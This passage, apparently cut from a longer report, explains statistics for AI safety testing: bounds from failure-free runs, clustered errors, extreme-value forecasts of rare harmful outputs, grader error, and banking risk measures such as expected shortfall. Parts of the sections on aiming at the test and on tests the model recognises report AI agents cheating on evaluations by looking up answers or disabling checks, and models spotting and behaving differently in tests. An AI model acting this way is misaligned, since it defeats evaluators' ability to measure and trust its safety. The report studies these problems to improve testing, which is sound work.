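Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, applied the same rule to driverless cars in 2016. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles Americans drive. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.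 Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require enough miles to observe about 96 deaths, which is 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

After years of commercial service, Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, just short of the lowest of these figures. Waymo's published comparison uses serious injuries and airbag deployments, which happen often enough to measure with less driving.

Testing a chatbot is much faster than road-testing a car. But the formula assumes that the tests are independent, and it is hard to find 30 million medical questions that differ in substance.

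### Tests that repeat one another

If a language model produces 100 variants of each of 100 questions, the resulting 10,000 tests contain much less information than 10,000 separate questions would.

To see why, suppose that every question is either safe or faulty, and that the chatbot fails on half the variants of a faulty one. A hundred variants are almost certain to expose a faulty question, so the developer has in effect tested 100 questions once each. If all of them pass, up to 3% of questions of this kind could still be faulty. Since the chatbot fails on half the variants of a faulty question, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.5%, or 15,000 failures a day.

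Survey statisticians have a general formula for this. If the tests come in clusters of m, and any two tests in the same cluster have correlation ρ, then n tests are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example ρ is about 0.5, so the effective sample size is 10,000/50.5, or about 198, and 1 − 0.05^(1/198) is again about 1.5%.

| Assumed correlation between variants | Effective number of tests | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at the bound |
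|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |

At a correlation of 0.5 between results on variants of the same question, most of the variants add little information. Reducing the number of variants per question from 100 to 10 lowers the effective sample only from 198 to 182. If the developer uses the same 10,000 tests on 1,000 questions with 10 variants each, the effective sample rises to 1,818.

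The formula is an approximation, because the correlation alone does not determine the chance of a clean run. If faulty questions differ widely in how often they fail, as the common beta-binomial model assumes, a correlation of 0.5 gives a bound of about 0.6% instead of 1.5%. Both are far above 0.03%, and a clean result gives no evidence of which is closer to the truth.

When a test does produce a mixture of passes and failures, the analyst can estimate the effect of clustering from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard method from the social sciences to language models. The clustered standard error is

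√( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of questions in the same cluster. If the model tends to get both right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Dividing 9,622 by the square of that ratio shows that the questions gave only about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. Analysts therefore can't apply the same correction to every test.

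The formula again gives zero for the clean chatbot test because every score equals the average. The developer has to estimate the correlation from other data, such as test results from an earlier version that failed more often.

Asking the same question repeatedly also has limited value. In one of Miller's examples, questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each one twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, because this changes the system under test. In one example, a model that answers two thirds of true-or-false questions correctly at the normal setting answers three quarters correctly at temperature zero.

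None of this is advanced statistics. Every routine in *evalci* (2026), a software package that applies clustered errors to model tests, is decades old, according to its developers. Official guidance has begun to recommend such methods. A draft guide to benchmark testing, on which NIST invited comments until March 2026, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against overgeneralising, according to the trade news site Executive Gov.

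NIST's more technical guide, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two quantities that a single score can hide. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that population, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A safety standard nearly always needs the generalised figure, since users will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

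Keller and colleagues fitted generalised linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. This method estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. It needs more assumptions than a simple average but usually gives narrower uncertainty intervals. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives the example of two tasks on which the models averaged about 83%. They answered each question fairly consistently on word problems about tables, but less consistently on logic problems.

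If a chatbot always fails on the same few questions, the developer can find and fix those failures, but if it occasionally fails on every question, a user who asks often enough will eventually get a dangerous answer.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends a Bayesian version of this approach and warns that ignoring the nested structure of test data can make a model look more or less capable than it is. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool for saving computing time, which keeps sampling where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, reports that the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in a test of 200 questions with ten tries at each.

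Early stopping needs more care when the aim is to rule out rare failures. After 500 answers without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.6%, even though the estimate may look stable. A developer who checks after every batch and stops at the first result that meets the limit gets several chances to pass, so the ordinary 95% bound no longer holds.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

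Testing each prompt only once can miss failures, because a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one on a later try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When 10,000 answers to each request were randomly sampled, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

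Each prompt has its own probability of producing a failure, which can be measured even when it is small. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures in deployment from a much smaller test. Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use the same theory to predict floods.

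The first step is to estimate p, the probability of failure, for every test prompt. Each p is then converted into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the theory suggests that for the highest scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to prompts rarer than any they had tested.

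This means that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 test prompts for the medical chatbot typically fails once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 typically fails once in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in prompts should multiply it by two thirds.

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p for the worst prompt | Probability that it fails |
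|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures, yet the worst prompt in a day's traffic is forecast to fail once in 15 tries. The average failure rate could still be tiny. The worst prompt matters most when even one failure is unacceptable, or when users can find and share that prompt.

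Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results on up to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic made them from. To save time, in most experiments they measured only the probability of one specific harmful sentence, not of other ways to give the same instructions.

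The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set failure probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
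| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority must have missed by much more to bring the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts from the bell curve. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled actual answers and checked them for a key word. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would fail in more than half of its tries.

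The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. A public chatbot's deployment may be a million times larger than its tests, and Jones and colleagues only suggest that the line would continue that far. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source and gave no error bars for their forecasts.

Estimating these inputs by sampling thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled answers from the copy, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For example, if the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it half the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.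 About 250 occurrences in 500 samples then give an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. Sampling directly from the original model would need 10 to 20 times as many samples for the same accuracy. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have.

Other work has found the forecasts less reliable on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

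Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several sources. Some of it is noise from fitting a line to a few points, which tends to make forecasts too high, and some comes from tails that curve. The most worrying source is a rare kind of prompt that the test misses. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users describes symptoms in a way that nearly always confuses the medical chatbot. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such user, while a million conversations contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the other prompts can't predict these failures. This may be why the method did better for Jones and colleagues, whose requests for each substance all came from the same instruction to the same model.

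Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2. Training a model against a measure can make the measure unreliable, since the model could, for instance, learn to leak the password later in its reply. They checked longer replies for this and found no leaks, but they tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters.

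For now, extrapolation looks more useful for warning of failures than for proving safety. A forecast of frequent failures is a good reason to delay a launch, but the test may be missing prompts that would cause failures, so a forecast of none is weak evidence of safety.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

The bounds so far account only for chance. A test can be large, independent and clean but still measure something other than the harm a regulator cares about, which is a failure of construct validity.

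*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) examines 210 safety benchmarks for such failures. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

| Feature | Share of the 210 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Evaluates only on fixed data prepared in advance | 89% |
| Covers only predefined, known risks | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 79% |
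| Tests only single exchanges, not conversations | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an outside framework, rule or standard | 38% |
| Specifies which risks it does not cover | 34% |

A test with a single exchange is a poor imitation of medical advice, because a real user may ask about indigestion and not mention the pain in his left arm until his fifth message. Pass rates also treat a needless clinic visit and a missed heart attack as equal failures. Only 36 of the benchmarks graded severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their grades.

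Yu and colleagues also criticise calling the share of failures on a chosen set of prompts a "probability", and suggest "observed frequency" instead. Their ten recommendations include taking definitions from outside standards, listing known blind spots, recording the exact version of everything in the test, and sampling prompts from real conversations. They also want safety margins like those in engineering, so that a regulator would treat the test result as a lower bound on the real failure rate. Converting a score into an amount of harm requires further data on users and consequences.

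They built a small benchmark of simulated mental health conversations with American teenagers to illustrate this. Some prompts disclose a problem openly, while others hint at it, present it through role-play or reveal it over several messages. This is a clear improvement on asking one blunt question, although simulated teenagers may not behave like real ones.

A developer could check validity more directly by running the test on several past versions of the chatbot and seeing whether the versions with worse scores also failed more often in the logs. If they did not, a better score for the next version is weak evidence that it will fail less often.

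Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, raised similar questions about the policies in which AI companies set out when a model is too dangerous to release. Kasirzadeh treats such a policy as a measurement model that infers catastrophic risk, which is unobservable, from observable signs such as test results. The main example is the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023. Kasirzadeh finds six problems with it, including that it assesses models one at a time, although several models might cause a disaster together, and that it covers only direct causes. The policy also leaves its highest danger level open-ended, gives no justification for the size of loss that counts as catastrophic, and does not hold developers responsible for underrating their own models.

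Companies rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the result depends on how skilled and creative the testers are. Red-teamers search for failures instead of sampling typical use, so the share of their attacks that succeed does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Nor do 10,000 failed attacks justify an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, because the bound would apply only to future attacks of the same kind, and a determined criminal may try something else.

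Kasirzadeh suggests combining red-teaming with monitoring after release and with formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically. Kasirzadeh also advises developers to set more conservative limits and expand access in stages. Work on certification shows that formal proofs are realistic only for narrow properties, so monitoring and staged release are probably the more practical measures for a chatbot.

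### Different users and different words

A test result applies to the population that the test sampled. Suppose the medical chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations with fluent English speakers and 20 times in 10,000 with people writing in a second language. If the second group makes up 5% of the test, the measured rate is about 2 in 10,000. If it makes up 30% of real conversations, the true rate is 6.7 in 10,000, more than three times as high.

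A developer who knows each group's real share of use can correct the overall rate by estimating a failure rate for each group and weighting it by that share. The test must include enough people from each group, since 500 tests without a failure in the second group still leave an upper bound of 0.6% on that group's failure rate. Weighting cannot correct for a group missing from the test, or for people who start using the chatbot only after it becomes popular.

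The wording of a request also affects how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. AISI found in April 2026 that phrasing also affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

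So a test with one wording per question can give a badly wrong estimate of the risk for that question. Differences this large also suggest that the correlation between rewordings may be lower than 0.5 for some models, in which case each rewording would add more information than in the earlier example. A sensible design uses many questions with a few natural rewordings of each, and clusters standard errors by question because results for rewordings of the same question are correlated.

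### Mistakes by the grader

Nobody can read millions of answers, so developers usually have another language model grade them. If the grader misses some failures and raises some false alarms, the observed rate is

observed rate = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

Suppose the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, and the grader misses 10% of failures and flags 1% of safe answers. The observed rate is then about 103 in 10,000, more than 30 times too high. A 1% false alarm rate would be excellent in most jobs, but here the false alarms far outnumber the real failures. Doctors can correct this fairly easily by reading the 103 flagged answers and throwing out the false alarms.

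Missed failures are harder to deal with because they are hidden among the thousands of answers that the grader passed. If doctors reread 300 of those answers and find nothing wrong, the zero-failure bound is 1%, which means that as many as 10,000 failures a day could still be getting past the grader. The 10,000 automatic tests therefore support a claim hardly any stronger than the 300 answers people read would support on their own.

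Planting known failures is a more efficient way to measure the grader's miss rate. If the grader catches all 100 dangerous answers written by doctors, its miss rate is probably below 3%, and the upper bound on the chatbot's failure rate rises only from 3 to about 3.1 in 10,000. This works only if the planted answers resemble the chatbot's real mistakes, because a grader that catches blatantly dangerous advice may still miss a subtly wrong answer in a confident tone.

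*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample. The network's ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The guide also suggests using several graders and measuring their agreement. AISI has published a statistical model that estimates a grader's errors together with the test result, and gives a range of likely values instead of one figure.

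The sample must be large enough to give a precise estimate. In the mental health benchmark, the automatic grader agreed exactly with an expert on 23 of 30 answers (77%). With so few answers, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 90%.

### Aiming at the test

Developers want their models to pass, and repeated attempts weaken the evidence even if nobody cheats. Suppose a version of the chatbot has a failure rate exactly at the 95% upper bound, so it has a 5% chance of completing the test with no failures. If the developer makes 20 such versions and tests each one separately, the chance that at least one has no failures is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Releasing that version and publishing only its result would be misleading.

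The remedy is to reserve some questions for the final test. The International Network recommends using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust the test set-up and 20% to 30% only for the final result, with a handful of others for early exploration. It describes mixing these sets as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its guide is about testing capabilities, but the same rule makes sense for safety tests. However, a small final set limits how low the bound can go. If 2,000 of 10,000 questions remain for the final test, the lowest possible bound is 0.15%.

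Test questions can also leak into training data, and a model may then reproduce the approved answers without having become safer on new questions. In July 2026, NIST launched a testing programme that keeps its data hidden from developers (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). The programme starts with models that process images and text in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so it will not yet help to test a medical chatbot.

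Models that can act on a computer may also score well by looking up the answers online or switching off the checks they are failing. AISI reported in July that it found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Evaluators can block internet access and search the transcripts for shortcuts, but they can only look for shortcuts they have thought of.

### Tests that the model recognises

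A model may also behave differently because something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. Real users rarely write the way testers do, and a simulated hospital may contain clues that a real one would not. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an AI agent into a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still named AISI and identified one of its human operators.

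A chatbot that recognises tests could make a safety bound much weaker. Suppose it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves more safely in them than in real use. Only the other 2,000 tests are informative about real use, so the upper bound after a run with no failures is 0.15% instead of 0.03%, or 1,500 failures a day. If the chatbot recognises every test, the tests provide no bound on its failure rate in real use.

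Nobody knows how to measure that share reliably, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Evaluators can search that reasoning for remarks about being tested, and the International Network asks them to report any they find.

More realistic tests help, and the most realistic test is actual use. A developer could release the chatbot to a small group first and have doctors read a random sample of the conversations, with the users' consent. The conversations would contain no artificial clues that the chatbot was being tested, and users would choose their own words. But failures would affect real people. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, about three people would get dangerous advice in the first 10,000 conversations, and the doctors would have to read quickly enough to warn them.

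## Measuring rare and very large losses

A failure rate doesn't measure how severe each failure is, and the average loss can be small even when a rare failure would be disastrous. Banks and insurers have long dealt with losses that range from trivial to ruinous, and they use two measures of the largest losses.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is the amount that a loss has a stated probability, such as 95%, of not exceeding. If L is the loss and α is the stated probability,

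VaR_α(L) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst share of cases, which is the worst 5% when α is 95%. It averages VaR over every level from α up to 1:

ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, for u from α to 1

Suppose that two AI systems each cause a loss in 4% of cases. System A loses $1 million each time and System B loses $1 billion. Both have a 96% chance of losing nothing, so the 95% VaR is zero for both. The worst 5% of cases are the 4% with a loss plus another 1% without one, so the ES of System A is

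(4% × $1 million + 1% × $0) / 5% = $0.8 million

and the ES of System B is $800 million.

The value of ES can depend on its exact definition. A glossary from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, describes ES as the average of all potential losses "exceeding the VaR". System A's VaR is zero and every loss above zero is $1 million, so this definition, taken literally, gives an ES of $1 million. Averaging the losses at or above the VaR includes every case and gives only $40,000. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared several such definitions and showed that they can disagree when the loss distribution has jumps. The formula above always uses exactly the worst 5% of cases. Its result also changes smoothly with the level, while System A's VaR jumps from zero to $1 million when the level passes 96%.

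Both ES and expected harm separate the two systems. Expected harm is $40,000 for A and $40 million for B. Whenever losses happen in 5% of cases or fewer, the 95% ES is 20 times the average, so it adds no information. In the made-up risk table for the medical chatbot, only 0.11% of conversations cause a loss and the average is $1.20, so the 95% ES is $24 per conversation. The stricter 99.9% ES is more useful. It is about $1,180, because the worst thousandth of conversations contains all of the deaths and delays.

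A limit on VaR or ES is meaningless unless it states the period, which matters as much as the confidence level. Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations a day and its failures are independent. Needless clinic visits and ordinary delays then cost about $700,000 on a typical day. About 9.5% of days also include at least one death or permanent injury, each counted as a $5 million loss. The 95% VaR is therefore zero for a single conversation but about $5.7 million for a day, and the daily ES is about $6.2 million.

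The VaR of several systems together can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. With two independent copies of System A, the chance that at least one causes a loss is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the pair has a 95% VaR of $1 million, although each copy alone has a VaR of zero. A regulator who approved products one at a time could pass every one of them and still have a market that exceeds the limit. The ES of the pair is about $1.03 million, less than the $1.6 million sum of the two copies' separate ES values. Acerbi and Tasche proved that the ES of a combination never exceeds the sum of the ES values of its parts. This is one of four properties that make a risk measure "coherent".

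### The banking precedent

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses before depositors suffer. International rules used to tie the capital for trading losses to a 99% VaR over ten days, and this capital was too small in the financial crisis that began in 2007. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) partly blamed VaR, because it did not capture the tail and gave banks an incentive to take on tail risk. For example, a trader can sell insurance against an event with a probability of 0.5%. The trade almost always makes money, and the possible payout does not raise the 99% VaR, however large it is.

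The Committee chose a 97.5% ES instead, which it expected to capture a broadly similar level of risk. If losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the two measures are nearly identical, with the 99% VaR 2.33 standard deviations above the average and the 97.5% ES 2.34 above it. When extreme losses are more common than the bell curve implies, the ES is higher than the VaR and the bank needs more capital.

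Several other parts of the proposal would matter just as much for AI. Banks would calibrate ES to the worst twelve months in a record going back at least to 2005, since data from a recent calm period had made trading look safe just before the crisis. Each trading desk would compare its forecasts with its actual daily results, and a desk that failed this test would have to use a standard formula instead of its own model. Risks with too little data would get a separate capital charge based on a stress scenario. The Committee also limited the credit for diversification, because correlations had proved "extremely unstable" in times of stress.

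ES is harder than VaR to check against results. If a 95% VaR is right, losses exceed it on about 5% of days, and anyone can count those days. ES has no check this simple. It is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule reliably gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true ES alone. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) shows that among the spectral measures, a family of coherent measures that generalises ES, only the plain average is elicitable. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, still consider ES a good measure and suggest checking it through VaR at four different levels. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) shows that forecasters can also report the two measures together and receive a joint score.

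Putting the change into law has taken more than a decade. The Basel Committee (2016) confirmed the move to ES, and its *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) set a start date of January 2022. The EU postponed its version by two years and then, in June 2026, adopted measures to soften it for three years from January 2027, because delays elsewhere could put European banks at a disadvantage (European Commission, *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). Finadium's *UK regulator consults on Basel 3.1 with FRTB delayed to 2028* describes a similar British proposal for the part that relies on banks' own models. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) contains US regulators' proposal to replace VaR with ES. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision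 expected a final vote that month.

The precedent shows that regulators can write a tail average such as ES into a binding rule, and that VaR is a poor choice if companies can shift their losses beyond the cut-off. But it does not show that anyone can estimate the ES of an AI system. Trading desks have daily prices and about 250 results a year to compare with their forecasts. A chatbot's harms have no market price, and the worst of them may never have happened.

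Losses from AI failures look more like what banks call operational risk, which covers fraud, computer breakdowns and other failures of people, processes and systems. Large banks could once use their own statistical models to set the capital they held against this risk. ORX, an operational risk association, records that the Basel Committee proposed scrapping the models in March 2016 and published the final replacement in December 2017. Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?* quotes the Committee's complaints about the models' "inherent complexity" and the lack of comparability between banks. The replacement combines a measure of the bank's business with its past losses, and the current US proposal would set the capital requirement in line with business volume. In American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, Travis Hill, who chairs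 the US deposit insurer, doubts that regulators can accurately measure operational risk with a complex formula.

Bank regulators chose a better tail measure where data were plentiful and stopped relying on firms' own tail models where data were scarce. AI regulators could easily copy a crude charge on volume, for example by requiring a reserve per million conversations. But a careful company and a careless one of the same size would have to hold the same reserve, so the rule would give them little reason to make their systems safer. Capital also has a different purpose from a safety limit. It keeps a bank solvent after its own losses, whereas the harm from a chatbot falls mostly on other people, and a reserve can compensate them but can't prevent the harm.

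### Perrier's model of a supply chain

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) to processes that include AI. Most safety tests examine a model in isolation, but Perrier examines how using AI for one step changes the risk of the whole process. The example is an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Perrier gives each stage a probability distribution, then replaces it with another if AI takes over that stage.

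| Stage | Without AI | With AI, normally | With AI, in rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error (%) | Normal, average 0, standard deviation 15 | Normal, average 0, standard deviation 10 | Lognormal, average 3.74 |
| Picking time | Gamma, average 10 | Gamma, average 8 | Pareto |
| Delivery time | Lognormal, average 3.08 | Lognormal, average 2.41 | Weibull |

Gamma, lognormal and Weibull distributions are lopsided curves that suit times and costs, which cannot be negative. The Pareto distribution has a much longer tail. Perrier sets the chance of a rare failure at about 2% each for the forecasting and picking stages. "Partial AI" replaces only the picking stage, and "full AI" replaces all three stages.

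Since nobody has long failure records for AI systems like these, Perrier proposes "lookalike" distributions, which borrow from a similar process that does have records. One method starts with data from ordinary warehouse machines and adds a small chance ε of an extreme failure:

AI picking time = machine picking time with probability 1 − ε, or an extreme time Z with probability ε

Experts would choose ε and the shape of Z, then later correct both using real data. The other method assumes that the AI behaves exactly like the process it replaces, refits the curve as results come in, and switches to a heavier tail if a statistical test shows a poor fit. This method is reasonable for typical performance but slow to reveal disasters. A failure that occurs one day in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in the first 300 days, and the old curve may fit well until it does.

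Perrier also sketches a way to fill the gap by having a language model generate plausible outcomes, which the analyst would fit as if they were observations. These are a weak substitute for real observations because they reflect what people have written about such systems. Generating ten times as many would make the statistical error look smaller without adding any evidence.

The next step is to connect the stages, since a bad forecast can slow picking. Perrier does this in two ways, one of which uses a Gaussian copula. A copula combines separate distributions into a joint one while leaving each of them unchanged. The computer draws three correlated numbers from a bell curve, converts each to a percentile, and finds the value at that percentile in the distribution for its stage. If all three are at the 84th percentile, for instance, the forecast error is 15, picking takes 14.3 and delivery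 takes 4.5.

The choice of copula can matter more than the correlation. Suppose two stages have a correlation of 0.5, and one of them has a 1-in-1,000 bad day. Under a Gaussian copula, the other stage has only about a 5% chance of an equally rare bad day. Under a t-copula with four degrees of freedom, another standard choice that Perrier mentions, the chance is about 26%. It is very hard to tell from everyday data which of these two copulas fits better.

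A Markov chain instead models the process as moving between states, such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, with a fixed probability for each move. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that at each of the three stages a normal process has a 90% chance of staying normal and a 0.5% chance of jumping straight to major failure, and that AI changes these to 95% and 1%. Days without any failure rise from 73% to 86%, but days with a direct jump from normal to major failure rise from 1.4% to 2.9%. AI could therefore make most days better and the worst days more frequent.

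Monte Carlo simulation then produces the risk measures. A computer might simulate 10,000 days, add up the three stages for each day, and sort the totals. The 500th worst total is roughly the 95% VaR, and the average of the worst 500 is the ES.

| Version | Average | Chance of a very high total | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 12.97 | 17% | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula, partial AI | 10.86 | 11% | 37.78 | 44.82 |
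| Copula, full AI | 11.83 | 5% | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.57 | 4% | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain, partial AI | 40.36 | 6% | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain, full AI | 43.94 | 11% | 166.60 | 210.77 |

A total counts as very high if it is above 30 in the copula version or above 100 in the Markov version. In the copula version, full AI lowers VaR by 29% but raises ES by 25%. A manager who watched only VaR would adopt AI everywhere, but might decide against it after seeing ES. In the Markov version, every figure gets worse as AI spreads, so the two measures agree.

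### Problems with the model

All of these results follow from distributions that Perrier assumed, so they illustrate the measures but are not evidence about AI. The conclusion that AI adoption "typically lowers mean outcomes but introduces heavier tails" also does not describe the simulations well. Only the copula version with full AI has both a lower average and a higher ES. With partial AI, the copula version improves on both, and in the Markov version the average rises with both partial and full AI.

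The copula totals also appear to add forecast errors, which are percentages, to picking and delivery times. Without AI, the average forecast error is 0, the average picking time is 10 and the average delivery time is 3.08. Their sum is 13.08, close to the reported average of 12.97. If Perrier had added the size of the forecast error regardless of its sign, the average would have been about 25. Assuming the total is normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between forecasting and picking, gives a VaR of 42.3, an ES of 49.7 and a 17% chance of exceeding 30, all close to the reported figures.

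A forecast that is 15% too high counts as 15 units of delay, and one that is 15% too low counts as 15 units saved, even though running out of stock saves no time. If every stage is at its 16th percentile, the total time is about −7.7 units, which is impossible. The forecast error also dominates the result, because without correlations it would account for about nine tenths of the variance. Most of the large fall in VaR comes from the assumption that AI cuts the standard deviation of that error from 15 to 10.

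Perrier meant to add rare, dangerously large errors to 2% of the AI forecasts, but the chosen numbers make these "extreme" errors mostly smaller than the ordinary ones. The extreme errors come from a lognormal distribution with an average of 3.74 and exceed 10 only about 5% of the time, while ordinary errors exceed 10 in one direction or the other about 32% of the time.

So the jump in ES under full AI must have another cause. The Pareto tail in picking is unlikely to explain the jump by itself, because partial AI has the same tail and its ES fell. The cause could be the Weibull distribution for delivery, or a few extreme draws from the Pareto distribution in one simulation and not the other. Perrier does not report the Pareto index, the Weibull parameters, the correlations or the Markov probabilities, and gives no margins of error for the results.

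These faults can be fixed by converting each forecast error into the delay or cost it causes, and by running the simulation with a range of values for every uncertain parameter. The method would then be useful to a company that has good records for most of its process and wants to know how bad the AI stage would have to be before the total became unacceptable.

### Heavy tails and scarce data

The missing Pareto index matters because it can decide whether ES exists at all. In a Pareto distribution with a minimum loss m, the chance of a loss greater than x is

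P(L > x) = (m/x)^a

where a is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. VaR is always finite, and if a is greater than 1,

ES = VaR × a/(a − 1)

| Tail index a | ES as a multiple of VaR |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 or less | Infinite |

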